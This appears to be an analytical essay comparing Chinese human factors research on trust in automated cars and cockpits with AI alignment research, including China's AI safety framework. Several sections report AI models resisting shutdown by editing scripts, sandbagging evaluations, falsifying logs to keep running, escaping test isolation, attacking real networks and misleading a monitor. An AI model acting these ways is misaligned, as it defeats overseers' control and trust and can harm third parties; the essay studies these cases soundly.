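The closest Chinese evidence on trust in chatbots and similar AI comes from a trust game played with money. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025), adults played the game repeatedly with a partner described as an AI or as a human. They trusted both about equally at first, but as the game went on they invested more in the AI than in the human and were more willing to keep investing in it after a loss.

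Tan and colleagues explain this with a reinforcement learning model, in which players update their expectations after every round. In its simplest form, the rule is:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (result − old expectation)

Participants had a lower learning rate for bad results when they played with the AI, so each bad result lowered their expectations less. For example, suppose a player expects a partner to cooperate 60 per cent of the time and the partner then fails to cooperate, which counts as 0. With a learning rate of 0.3, the expectation falls to 42 per cent, but with a rate of 0.1 it falls only to 54 per cent.

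Tan and colleagues describe trust in AI as more resilient than trust in humans, but this could equally be a calibration problem. If the AI and the human are equally unreliable, a player who learns more slowly from the AI's failures will overtrust it for longer. Learning slowly is useful only when failures are mostly due to chance.

It would be risky to apply this directly to people who use a chatbot for work. A player in a trust game finds out immediately whether the partner has returned money. A user who asks a chatbot to summarize a contract may never discover that the summary left out a clause, and so would not learn from the error.

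Control rooms are also largely missing, although Chinese engineering psychologists studied them decades ago. Of the nine computational models of trust that Xie and Zhou tabulate, five concern cars and none concerns a control room. Findings about drivers may not apply well to plant operators, because operators are trained professionals who work with the same system for years and may have minutes rather than seconds to respond.

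### Was higher trust mistaken for safer use?

Some studies probably did treat higher trust as the goal. *The Effect of AR HUD on Enhancing the Driver's Trust*, a study of displays that project information into the driver's view, states that aim in its title. It argues that researchers have done too little work on how these displays can enhance trust under challenging conditions. But an automated car is most likely to fail in those conditions, so more trust may be the wrong goal there. For example, a display might make drivers rely on the car in the rain.

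The eight drivers in that study were aged 20 to 29, with an average age of 22. They drove in front of three screens, using a gaming wheel. Even if the display had no effect, there would be a 7 per cent chance of at least seven of the eight drivers responding in the same direction. A group this small and young can help designers find obvious faults in a display, but it can't show how older or more experienced drivers would react.

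Simulators also have a more basic problem: trust, by Lee and See's definition, requires something to lose, and people in a simulator can't lose much. A driver who lets a simulated car hit simulated cones risks only embarrassment. People may therefore rely on the automation more than they would on a road, or take over for fun. Simulators are still the right place to start, because making a real car fail at random on a motorway would be unsafe. But a comparison between two displays is likely to carry over to the road better than the exact level of trust.

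Acceptance is another outcome that people can confuse with safety. Xie and Zhou report experiments by Xie and colleagues (2025), who reworded trust questionnaires to measure whether people felt trusted by the machine, with items such as "In this scenario, I think the intelligent machine trusts my decision." When an automated car or other AI accepted people's suggestions, they felt trusted, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it. When it refused, they felt distrusted and liked it less. A carmaker could use this finding to make a car that is popular but accepts bad suggestions.

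The Chinese experiments provide fairly good evidence that displays, warnings and experience change how much people trust a machine. They provide weaker evidence that people then rely on it at better times, and little evidence that fewer people would get hurt. The best evidence for better-timed reliance comes from Gao Qi and colleagues' experiment. In 2021, Gao Zaifeng and colleagues asked for real-time measures and for studies that apply better outside the laboratory. Liu, Dong and Yan (2026), in *Evolutionary Pathways, Key Challenges, and Future Prospects*, still list building and maintaining dynamic trust among the main obstacles to drivers and cars working together.

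### When the car doubts its driver

A car that scores its driver can use the score to overrule the driver, which is the same problem that the human-factor agent raises in the cockpit. Xie and Zhou describe an account by Qi and colleagues in which the AI assesses its own state and the user's to determine who should have control. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), who work for a Beijing electric-car company, describe something similar as industrial practice in *自动驾驶系统中人机协同的认知决策一体化机制研究* (*Research on Cognitive Decision Integration Mechanism of Human-Machine Collaboration in Automated Driving System*). The system assesses whether the driver can do the task, then either waits for instructions or acts by itself. They also insist that a person always remains in the loop and further judges what the system does, though it is hard to see how a driver can do that when the system acts without waiting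 for instructions.

There is a good argument for letting the car act without the driver's permission. A driver asleep at 100 kilometres an hour endangers other people, and automatic emergency braking already works this way. Xie and Zhou acknowledge the conflict, noting that such systems can make driving much safer but that people should keep the final say in law and ethics, including the power to switch an AI off.

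How much the car should be allowed to do depends on how good its estimate is. Suppose, in the rain from the earlier example, that an alert driver is right 80 per cent of the time, a drowsy one 50 per cent and the car 60 per cent. The car should then take over only from drowsy drivers. Suppose also that drivers are drowsy 10 per cent of the time, and that the car's drowsiness detector is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the driver is drowsy. As with monitoring pilots for incapacitation, most alarms would be false, with only about 31 per cent involving a drowsy driver. Drivers would be right 71 per cent of the time on average during alarms, so a car that took over at every alarm would make worse decisions than the drivers it replaced.

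The same detector would be good enough for sounding a chime or suggesting a break, because a false alarm would do little harm. Designers could therefore require much stronger evidence for taking control than for giving a warning, and let the driver cancel the takeover by deliberately moving the wheel. Drivers who feel distrusted might switch the whole system off, and these measures would also reduce that risk.

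The objection is also about surveillance. To estimate a driver's reliability, a car may need to record their gaze, pulse and mistakes, and other people want these records. Tesla's insurance business already uses the safety score to set premiums in some American states. Xie and Zhou give credit ratings and automated screening of job applications as further examples of a machine's trust in people. Those systems do not work with the person on a shared task, and someone with a low score is refused a loan or an interview.

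Xie and Zhou also propose monitoring airline pilots in real time and giving each a combined score. The system could use the score to decide when to step in, and the airline could use it to plan training. The score could help by showing who needs practice, but a pilot who thinks a low score could end their career has a reason to fly by hand as little as possible. If pilots did this, the system would make Bainbridge's irony worse.

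Worries about monitoring may affect trust before anyone gets into the car. *The impact of privacy risk perception on initial trust in autonomous vehicle* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that professionals and non-professionals respond differently to privacy risk. An engineer may want to know where the data goes, for example, while other buyers may not want a camera filming them at all. Carmakers could meet some of these concerns by processing the recordings inside the car, deleting them after each trip and showing drivers their own scores.

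Privacy rules don't settle who is responsible for a wrong score, though. Wang and Liu borrow two conditions from the theory of meaningful human control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to human values and moral reasons. "Tracing" requires a clear line of responsibility back to people. If a car wrongly classifies its driver as drowsy, blocks them from steering and hits something, tracing assigns responsibility to whoever at the company set the confidence threshold for blocking, rather than to the driver.

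## What does this research say about AI that escapes human control?

An AI model can resist people without anyone having planned it, unlike a car that wrongly shuts out its driver because of a threshold someone at the company chose. In their review of the Zhejiang group's work, Gao and colleagues mention a May 2025 report that OpenAI's model o3 refused an order to shut down and altered system code. Final human authority depends on the machine giving way when a person steps in, which o3 reportedly did not do.

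### How human factors authors describe the problem

The shutdown report is the review's only example of an AI resisting people. Gao and colleagues took it from an article on the Chinese platform WeChat, not from the original test. The word *shikong* (失控), loss of control, appears once, just before the shutdown report, in a warning about black-box systems that users cannot understand or predict. The review uses the term "value alignment" twice and does not mention deception.

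In the 2026 chapter on human-centred AI, Xu attributes loss of control to a poor relationship between people and machines, which can also make people dependent. Xu's list of AI's main limitations includes an "autonomy effect", in which automation confuses operators, they lose track of the situation and their manual skills fade. In this account, people lose control without the AI taking it from them.

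This research can also use "alignment" in a narrower sense than alignment researchers do. Gao and colleagues call the ethics corner of Xu's triangle "ethically aligned design", which they explain as avoiding discrimination and upholding fairness. An AI system could meet that standard and still resist being switched off.

These are prominent texts from a large literature, so they are better evidence of how leading authors describe the problem than of how often the whole field discusses it.

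### Does neglect of human needs explain a refusal to shut down?

Gao and colleagues blame developers for focusing on technical performance and overlooking people's needs, values and ways of thinking. They give the same explanation for AI's fragility, its biases and the danger, raised by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that AI with a command of language could destroy social consensus. This explanation is too broad to account for any one of these problems in much detail.

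The diagnosis is partly right. If developers reward a model only for finishing tasks, it may learn to treat a shutdown as one more obstacle. The boat in *CoastRunners* went wrong in much the same way.

But users mostly want their tasks finished. A developer who had interviewed thousands of them might reward finishing tasks even more strongly, and get a model that resists shutdown more. Knowing what people need helps a developer choose what to reward, but it doesn't tell the developer what the model has learned from the reward or what it will do in a situation that never came up in training.

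Gao and colleagues describe the refusal as disobedience out of "self-preservation" (their quotation marks). The model may instead have learned to complete its task whatever gets in the way. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by ordering some shutdowns in the middle of a task and others after the last task is finished. If the model resisted only in the middle of a task, that would suggest it was trying to finish the task. Developers might then largely solve the problem by rewarding the model for stopping when told, whereas a model that had learned to protect itself might resist in many other situations too.

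Gao and colleagues also conclude that the traditional view of AI as a tool fails as soon as an algorithm stops following human commands. This is a strange argument for treating AI as a teammate, because a tool that keeps running after its owner switches it off is a faulty tool that needs a better switch. Shneiderman, who prefers "supertools" to teammates, could cite the same case to support his view.

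The Zhejiang models also depend on honest communication. In the team model, if an AI system falsely reports that it has stopped, that report becomes part of the team's understanding like any other information. As in the roadworks case, the person finds the error only by checking. People have less reason to check a display that is usually right, so deception is a problem even within this school's own framework.

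### Value alignment and controllability among the five groups of methods

Gao and colleagues sort the ways of putting human-centred AI into practice into five groups. They do not apply these to the shutdown case, so the examples in the last column are invented:

| Group | Methods it includes | Possible use against a model that disables its shutdown script |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred strategy | Human value alignment, AI based on both data and knowledge, human-machine hybrid intelligence | Train the model to accept being stopped |
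| Computing and modelling | Human-centred machine learning, explainable AI | Find out what led the model to change the script |
| Human controllability | Meaningful human control, human-in-the-loop design, management of machine behaviour | Keep the script where the model cannot edit it |
| Interaction design | Human-AI collaboration, interaction technology, experience design | Alert the operator that the model is still running |
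| Standards and governance | Ethical standards, governance of algorithms and data | Require a shutdown test before release |

Value alignment is therefore one method within the first group, meant to make designs fit people's core values. Controllability is a whole group, meant to keep people in charge of key decisions. In the school's diagram of collaboration, AI empowers people through value alignment, while people exercise final control over AI through a separate path.

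Separating control from alignment is sensible, because people need control most when alignment has failed. But some of the control methods work only if the model is at least partly aligned. For example, a person in the loop can reject a proposed action, but this achieves little if the model carries it out by another route. By contrast, moving the shutdown script out of the model's reach doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

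Gao and colleagues name both methods in their review but give no procedure for either, and refer readers to their methodological framework. A procedure for value alignment would have to specify whose values count when a driver and a pedestrian want different things, and how to check that the model has learned them. The closest the review comes is a plan for future research to develop measurable indicators of human-centred values and build them into the design, training and monitoring of AI.

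The plan for controllability is mainly to develop better explanations, so that users can understand, trust and control generative AI and robots. This would help a user whose AI system is merely confusing, but much less if the explanation were false.

### Zhu Ao and colleagues on moral alignment

Zhu and colleagues, psychologists in Beijing, devote a section of their review of shared decisions to "moral alignment" (*daode duiqi*, 道德对齐). They argue that machines disregard human values for two reasons, one of which is bias in the training data. For example, some commercial face recognition systems were less accurate for women and people of African descent because the data contained more white and male faces.

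The other reason is that machines are too rational. They follow mathematical models and can't use intuition, experience and moral feeling to weigh several goals, as people do. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an automated car that sacrifices an innocent person to save a larger number.

The idea of an over-rational machine is closer to what worries alignment researchers than Gao and colleagues' diagnosis is. *CoastRunners* is a good example, since the boat pursued its score regardless of anything the score left out. The car that sacrifices one person to save several is a weaker example, because people disagree about whether that is right, and the car may be following a moral view that some of its passengers share.

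Zhu and colleagues list four remedies, which are unbiased data, corrected algorithms, robots with emotional intelligence, and moral rules for automated cars. The first two address bias fairly directly. Emotional intelligence is a more doubtful safeguard, because a machine that reads people's feelings well might take better account of them but would also be better at persuading someone not to switch it off.

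Zhu and colleagues also worry that people who make decisions with a machine may try to shift the blame onto it, and they want the law to make clear who is responsible. This is a real problem, but it involves a machine that works as designed. The article does not discuss deception or resistance to shutdown. Zhu and colleagues last revised it in April 2024, a year before the o3 report, so they could hardly have discussed that case. Their account of preset rules and mathematical models also fits older decision systems better than it fits language models, which learn much of their behaviour from human-written text.

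### Three versions of the national framework

Chinese officials address the same risk more directly. Their main document is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has issued every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

TC260's 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* already mentioned the possibility that AI could become self-aware and escape human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In *AI Safety in China #17*, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, called the framework's treatment of risks from the most advanced AI "substantial".

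*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Version 2.0 of the framework added trustworthy use and the prevention of loss of control to the principles of governance. TC260 warned that AI might one day suddenly become much more intelligent, gather outside resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control.

This version's new appendix puts loss of control first and calls for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority", according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). For extreme situations, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", much like the safeguards Li Guojie recommends. One-click control may not be enough if the model has access to the switch, because a model that can edit its own shutdown script can also disable the control.

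By version 3.0, refusing to stop had become a present risk. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), one of the risks under model safety is behaviour that departs from expectations. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box describes cases reported in the industry:

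- After receiving an order to stop, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some models that detected they were being evaluated deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and into real outside systems.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests harder to trust. A model that behaves differently during tests is the most awkward case for regulators, because any rule based on test results assumes that the model will behave the same way in use.

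TC260 also gives a more technical cause than Gao and colleagues do. It says developers do too little safety alignment during training, so models do not properly internalise the rules. This at least points developers to the training process, but it also implies that more of the same training would solve the problem, which may be optimistic.

The preface to version 3.0 adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of its development might exceed what people can predict and control. TC260 still lists escape from human control as a derivative risk and refusal to shut down as an endogenous one. Shi and colleagues divided the problem in a similar way for groups of drones.

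### How high a priority is loss of control?

In November 2025, between versions 2.0 and 3.0, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published a report on AI safety. CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry and is influential in setting standards. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. It rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence a "medium-low" priority, considering it very severe but unlikely in the near term, and advised long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It gave medium priority to data leaks by chatbots in certain industries, which are less severe but far more likely.

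The ranking depends heavily on how one combines the scores. Suppose a leak is 90 per cent likely and would do one unit of harm, while loss of control is 0.1 per cent likely and would do 10,000 units. The expected harm is then 0.9 units for the leak and 10 for loss of control, which reverses the ranking. CAICT could reply that nobody knows the probability of loss of control to within a factor of ten, and that rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet are mostly guesswork. That is a fair reason to delay detailed rules but a weak reason to delay research, because research takes years.

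CAICT also listed "alignment resistance" among model-level risks, and the o3 report was already six months old. So a low ranking for artificial general intelligence doesn't establish how urgently models that already resist instructions in tests need to be dealt with.

Opinion in China was divided even then. That same month, a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, discussed loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments. But Concordia AI noted that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts rather than political leaders were driving the discussion.

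Chinese leaders spoke more openly about this risk in 2026. In June, Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could lose control of AI if governments delay regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In July, Xi Jinping called for constantly improving measures to prevent loss of control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him, but MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on AI and had reason to pick encouraging statements.

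These signs come from other parts of the state, so they don't show that CAICT has changed its ranking. Day-to-day work still focuses more on ordinary failures. A 90-page TC260 report on agents, described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In May 2026 Concordia AI, which tests leading models, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

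### Did human factors researchers influence the framework?

There is no evidence that human factors researchers helped draft the AI Safety Governance Framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies that helped draft version 3.0, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data centre, and mentions research institutes and companies without naming them. For version 2.0, Sheehan and Singer mention technical organisations close to the government, laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. A human factors researcher at one of the universities may have taken part, but neither account mentions one. Gao and colleagues do not cite the framework.

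The two share ideas, above all that people should keep the final decision. But this idea is common in AI policy worldwide, so TC260 could have found it elsewhere. The framework's slogan is *yiren weiben* (以人为本, "putting people first"), which Chinese leaders were using in the early 2000s, long before Xu's triangle.

Xi is a more likely source for the principle on loss of control in version 3.0. In it, TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the same four measures Xi had listed, in the same order, two months earlier.

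### Neglect, or a focus on likelier failures?

A critic could say that the field has neglected AI systems with goals of their own. Gao and colleagues use the shutdown report to show that human-centred AI is urgently needed, but then review research on driving, cockpits and trust, in which the machine may be wrong or hard to understand but never works against the person. Better displays and calibrated trust would not stop a model that hides what it is doing.

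The defence of this research is that most harm from AI doesn't require a model that escapes human control. Xu cites a database of more than 1,000 AI incidents, including automated cars that killed pedestrians, trading programs that caused sudden market crashes and wrongful arrests after face recognition errors. Reported incidents rose by 56.4 per cent in 2024, to 233. In cases like these it matters a great deal whether someone was watching, understood what was happening and could step in, and few other researchers study that.

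Incident counts are a limited guide to priorities because they depend on what people notice and report, so they would miss a successful deception. They also cover only the systems people have used so far, and developers are now giving agents longer tasks and more access. The counts justify most of what human factors researchers do, but they don't justify assuming that the machine will always obey.

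The defence fits the field's experiments better than its larger claims. Psychologists aren't expected to retrain a language model, but Gao and colleagues present human-centred AI as an answer to the shutdown problem, so they should give some account of how it would help. They could develop part of that account in their own laboratory by having people supervise an agent that sometimes disables its stop command and keeps working, then measuring how long they take to notice with different displays. In some trials, the display would also need to give false information.

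## How does it differ from alignment research?

An experiment in which people supervise an agent that disables its stop command would be unusual in either field. Human factors researchers mostly work with machines that can be wrong but don't resist being stopped, and alignment researchers often test a model with nobody supervising it. The table shows the usual pattern, though both fields have exceptions.

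| | Human factors research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A person and a machine, sometimes with the organisation around them | A model, increasingly one that acts as an agent |
| Assumed source of failure | Poor fit between person and machine, opacity, misplaced trust | Wrong goals, or rewards that the model learns to game |
| Typical setting | Driving simulators, cockpits, control rooms | Training runs and staged software tasks |
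| Evidence | Takeover times, eye movements, questionnaires | Rates of misbehaviour, the model's written reasoning, its internal activity |
| Remedy | Better displays, training for people, a different division of control | Different rewards and training, monitoring of the model |
| Time horizon | Systems in use now or soon | Present models, and the more capable ones that may follow |

The unit of analysis affects what counts as a failure. Suppose developers reward a triage assistant whenever a nurse accepts its rating. It may learn to predict what a tired nurse will accept instead of how ill the patient is. If a senior nurse corrects a wrong rating, human factors researchers can say the hospital's system worked. Alignment researchers would still see a failure, because the assistant has learned the wrong goal and the next nurse may not notice an error. Conversely, an assistant with the right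 goal might present its ratings so confusingly that nurses ignore them, and alignment research has little to offer on that problem.

Researchers in both fields worry about opacity, but for different reasons. Human factors researchers see it as a cause of accidents, since a driver who can't predict what the car will do may take over too late. Alignment researchers see it mainly as an obstacle to finding out what a model has learned, and a model that everyone understood could still have a bad goal.

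The biggest practical difference is how easily researchers can repeat an experiment. A hazard such as traffic cones surprises a driver only once, so human factors researchers have to recruit more drivers or invent new hazards. Alignment researchers can restart a model from any point in a task, change one piece of information and run it again as often as their budget allows. In both fields, subjects may behave differently when there are signs that nothing is at stake.

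### Is the difference national?

These differences could be between disciplines, or partly between China and the West. If they are national, Chinese alignment researchers should share concerns with Chinese psychologists that Western alignment researchers mostly lack. If they are disciplinary, Chinese alignment papers should resemble Western alignment papers, and Chinese human factors papers should resemble Western ones.

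Researchers in both countries read each other's work, so the similarities could also come from borrowing. Borrowing would matter for a history of ideas, but much less for whether the researchers can understand each other now.

### Chinese alignment research

Concordia AI has the best counts of Chinese technical work on the safety of advanced AI. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia's July 2026 report counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. The report also identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten.

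Output nearly quadrupled in two years, although counts from a single month are noisy. The counts also include work outside alignment, such as preventing misuse in biology and chemistry or protecting agents from attackers.

The topics would be familiar to a Western alignment researcher. In 2024 they already included tests for "power-seeking". Concordia's newsletters have since covered papers on deception (*AI Safety in China #21*) and on agents that copy themselves (*AI Safety in China #23*).

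Concordia AI also describes *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a study by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telecoms company China Mobile. They gave ten leading models dilemmas in which an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. When shutdown seemed possible, agents falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating. Better reasoning shifted the misbehaviour from strategic deception to open rule-breaking that the agents justified to themselves, but didn't reduce it.

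The rates are high partly because the dilemmas forced a choice between the task and the rules, which ordinary work seldom does. Still, this is alignment research, and it comes from Liu Wei's university. Liu looks for intelligence in the whole system of person, machine and environment, while the study attributes the fault to the agent. Xu Wei and Gao Zaifeng's university, Zhejiang, also contributed to two papers in January 2026 on keeping language models safe after further training. Since the two fields differ this much even within one university, nationality can't be the main reason for the difference.

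Some of the Chinese work is closer to safety engineering. Researchers at Tianjin University built AIR, a system that detects an agent's mistakes as it runs, guides the agent in containing and repairing the damage, and writes rules to prevent a repeat. They report success rates above 90 per cent. But the agent does the repairs with its own tools, and a human factors researcher would also want to know what the person in charge sees during the repairs.

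In automated tests by researchers at Fudan University, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise misbehaviour as legitimate work. Both fields could use this finding. If the pattern holds more widely, the human factors assumption that machines are honest but fallible will be least accurate for the strongest agents.

Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, matched Chinese papers with Western ones in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. For example, he paired *DeceptionBench*, a Chinese test for deceptive behaviour, with the work of Apollo Research in Britain. At the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, he saw Chinese researchers cite Apollo and several other Western organisations as prior work and inspiration. Labenz chose his examples to argue against the American view that China doesn't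 care about AI safety, so they show that close counterparts exist but not what share of Chinese papers have one.

Researchers from both countries also set priorities together. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee of 14 people, five of them from Chinese institutions, including Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. Committee membership doesn't prove agreement. The committee apparently brought the two countries together more than the two disciplines, since none of the 14 is known mainly for human factors research.

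### Where nationality does seem to matter

Labenz reports a national difference in views on what developers should aim for. The Chinese safety researchers he met mostly wanted models that follow clear rules and reliably comply, and showed little interest in giving a model a good character of its own. He repeatedly asked whether anyone was working on a Confucian version of such a character, but found nobody who was. One professor replied that they were all engineers and none had really studied philosophy.

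This resembles the insistence on final human authority in Chinese human factors research, as we would expect if the difference were national. But many Western alignment researchers also want models to accept correction whatever values the models have, and Shneiderman, an American, is stricter about human control than Xu is. The evidence is also a visitor's impression from anonymous conversations. Comparing what researchers train models to do in papers from the two countries would give better evidence.

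Differences are easier to find outside research. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's July speech contrasts the Chinese debate with a Western one that emphasises existential risks from superintelligence. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that Chinese AI companies generally treat safety as a compliance matter, not as a research priority of their own. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026, and could match published safety results to only 31. Only nine of those models had results by launch.

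The companies may have run tests without publishing them, and a count that covers only Chinese models can't show that they differ from American ones. Labenz thinks the American average depends heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that much of the gap in safeguards would disappear without them. What companies disclose is also weak evidence of what university researchers study.

### Western human factors research on advanced AI

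Mica Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) updates Bainbridge's paper forty years on, and the American society HFES cites it in *The AI Danger In the Making*. Endsley argues that as AI becomes more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand and to compensate for its faults. She also argues that the more naturally AI communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it. These problems can arise even when the AI has the right goals. Her argument is very close to Xu's "autonomy effect", partly because Xu draws on her theory. One would also expect this similarity if the difference from alignment research is disciplinary.

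Paul Salmon's group at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia doesn't fit this pattern. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) examines an imaginary combat drone system run by artificial general intelligence. It uses a method called Work Domain Analysis–Broken Nodes, in which analysts diagram a system's purposes, the values it should respect, its functions and the equipment it needs. They then "break" these items one at a time and ask what could go wrong. If they break the value "avoid civilian casualties", for example, they ask how the drones might complete a mission without that value.

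Salmon, McLean and colleagues reached a conclusion that could have come from an alignment researcher. They concluded that the most critical risks arise when the system pursues its goals at the expense of other values or becomes too intelligent for people to manage, rather than when it performs poorly.

*When tomorrow comes*, a later study of a similar system by Salmon, Baber and colleagues, added a method that breaks links instead, for example by supposing one part of the system fails to pass information to another. The study found five kinds of risk: poor performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, excessive control, and enfeeblement, in which people become weaker by depending on the machine. These include the main worries of both fields.

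These methods are good at making analysts look beyond the obvious failures, but they can't show how likely any failure is. No such drone exists yet, so the analysts' predictions can't be checked against a real system. Analysts who know the ideas about superintelligence may well read those ideas into their diagrams.

Salmon's work shows that human factors methods can address wrong goals when researchers ask about them. The leading Chinese texts mention loss of control but contain no comparable analysis. This might be a national difference within human factors research, but one unusual group in Australia is weak evidence for that. A Chinese team could apply the same methods to a similar system, such as the drone groups that Shi and colleagues studied, and see whether goal alignment appears on its list too.

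Human factors researchers in both countries also seem to have little influence. Salmon and colleagues found little evidence that their field was contributing to programmes to develop artificial general intelligence, and there is no evidence that Chinese human factors researchers helped draft the national framework.

The difference is mostly disciplinary. Nationality affects companies, public debate and possibly the preference for rules more than it affects the questions researchers ask about a model or a driver.

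### One set of incidents, read in two ways

A single company can also explain a failure in both ways. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, tests how well the models can break into computer systems by giving them fictional targets in a closed network. In 2026 it discovered that some of these tests had been open to the internet by mistake, and that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems.

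Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But by September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and concluded, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that the models had been misaligned.

An investigator applying human factors theory to the case would start with the people and the set-up. The internet connection resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, and neither knew it was there. Nobody had checked every possible route to the internet beforehand. In their instructions, the models were incorrectly told that they had no internet access and were given no limits on where they could search. Anthropic had also left off the usual safeguards against hacking, because it wanted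 to measure what the models could do without them.

The investigator would then ask what the operators could see. Nobody was monitoring the logs in real time, although single runs took 10 or more hours of active work. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic began its review only in late July, after OpenAI reported a similar incident. The operators were in much the same position as the driver at the roadworks, because people who believe a network is closed have little reason to check it.

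An alignment researcher would start with the models and ask why they discounted evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise it as real.

The Zhejiang group's team model also holds that an agent's expectations shape how it interprets new information, so a false briefing could have caused an honest mistake. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted it from points during the incident and made it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Being mistaken about where it was apparently wasn't its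 only fault. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. This looks more like the misunderstanding human factors theory would predict, although attacking a real company without asking was still reckless.

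An investigator who considered only the set-up could have closed the connection and stopped there. That would have prevented these incidents, as Anthropic believes, but Mythos 5 would still have tended to explain away inconvenient evidence and might have acted on that tendency elsewhere.

Looking only at the model would also leave a large risk. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. This is a real improvement, but if ten independent runs had the same faulty connection, a model with a 30 per cent rate would still have a 97 per cent chance of doing harm at least once. The rate outside a simulation could be quite different, but retraining is no substitute for checking the network.

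Both readings of the case apply to one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses another AI model to review Claude's actions. When tested on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. It flagged about 50 per cent when researchers removed Claude's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results. Alignment researchers would see a model whose biased reasoning misled its monitor, while human factors researchers would see a supervisor that relied on the account of the party it was supposed to check.

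### Is "misalignment" the new "pilot error"?

The history of human factors research suggests a serious criticism of alignment research. Calling a failure "misalignment" could place the fault with whoever acted last, as calling a crash "pilot error" did before Chapanis examined the cockpit controls. The people who connected the network, wrote misleading instructions or didn't watch the logs would then get less attention than they should.

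Alignment researchers can answer with Chapanis's own method of comparing cockpits with different controls. Anthropic made a similar comparison by changing the evidence shown to Mythos 5, and the model mostly carried on. Different models also behaved very differently in the same simulated situation, so the situation can't fully explain their behavior. A developer can retrain a model, whereas an air force has to work with human pilots, so finding a fault in the model is useful in a way that blaming a pilot was not.

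I think this is a good answer for Mythos 5, but it depends on someone making the comparison. For Opus 4.7, changing the circumstances did change the behaviour, so calling the result misalignment without testing this would have repeated the old mistake.

Alignment researchers can object that designing AI around what people want may make it less safe. Anthropic, for example, reports that it trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had extra training in respecting boundaries, which included rewarding it for giving up when a task was impossible. Anthropic gave the other no such training and penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the extra training a mistake that probably made the model less aligned.

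Human factors researchers could reply that asking employees which version they prefer is a poor test of usability. Their field has long distinguished what people like from what helps them work safely. A proper study would also have looked at how well people could supervise each version. It might have found that some of the questions were worth the annoyance, since a question can show that the model has misunderstood.

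The reply is fair, but the study might still have missed the problem. People trying out a model on ordinary work would seldom see what it does when a task is impossible and it can continue only by crossing a boundary. Human factors researchers would have had to include such a task on purpose, and to think of it they would need to know enough about how models fail. Evidence about remedies is also thin in the neighbouring field of workplace safety. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI's dangers to workers, found that advice on controlling those dangers rests mostly on opinion and experience.

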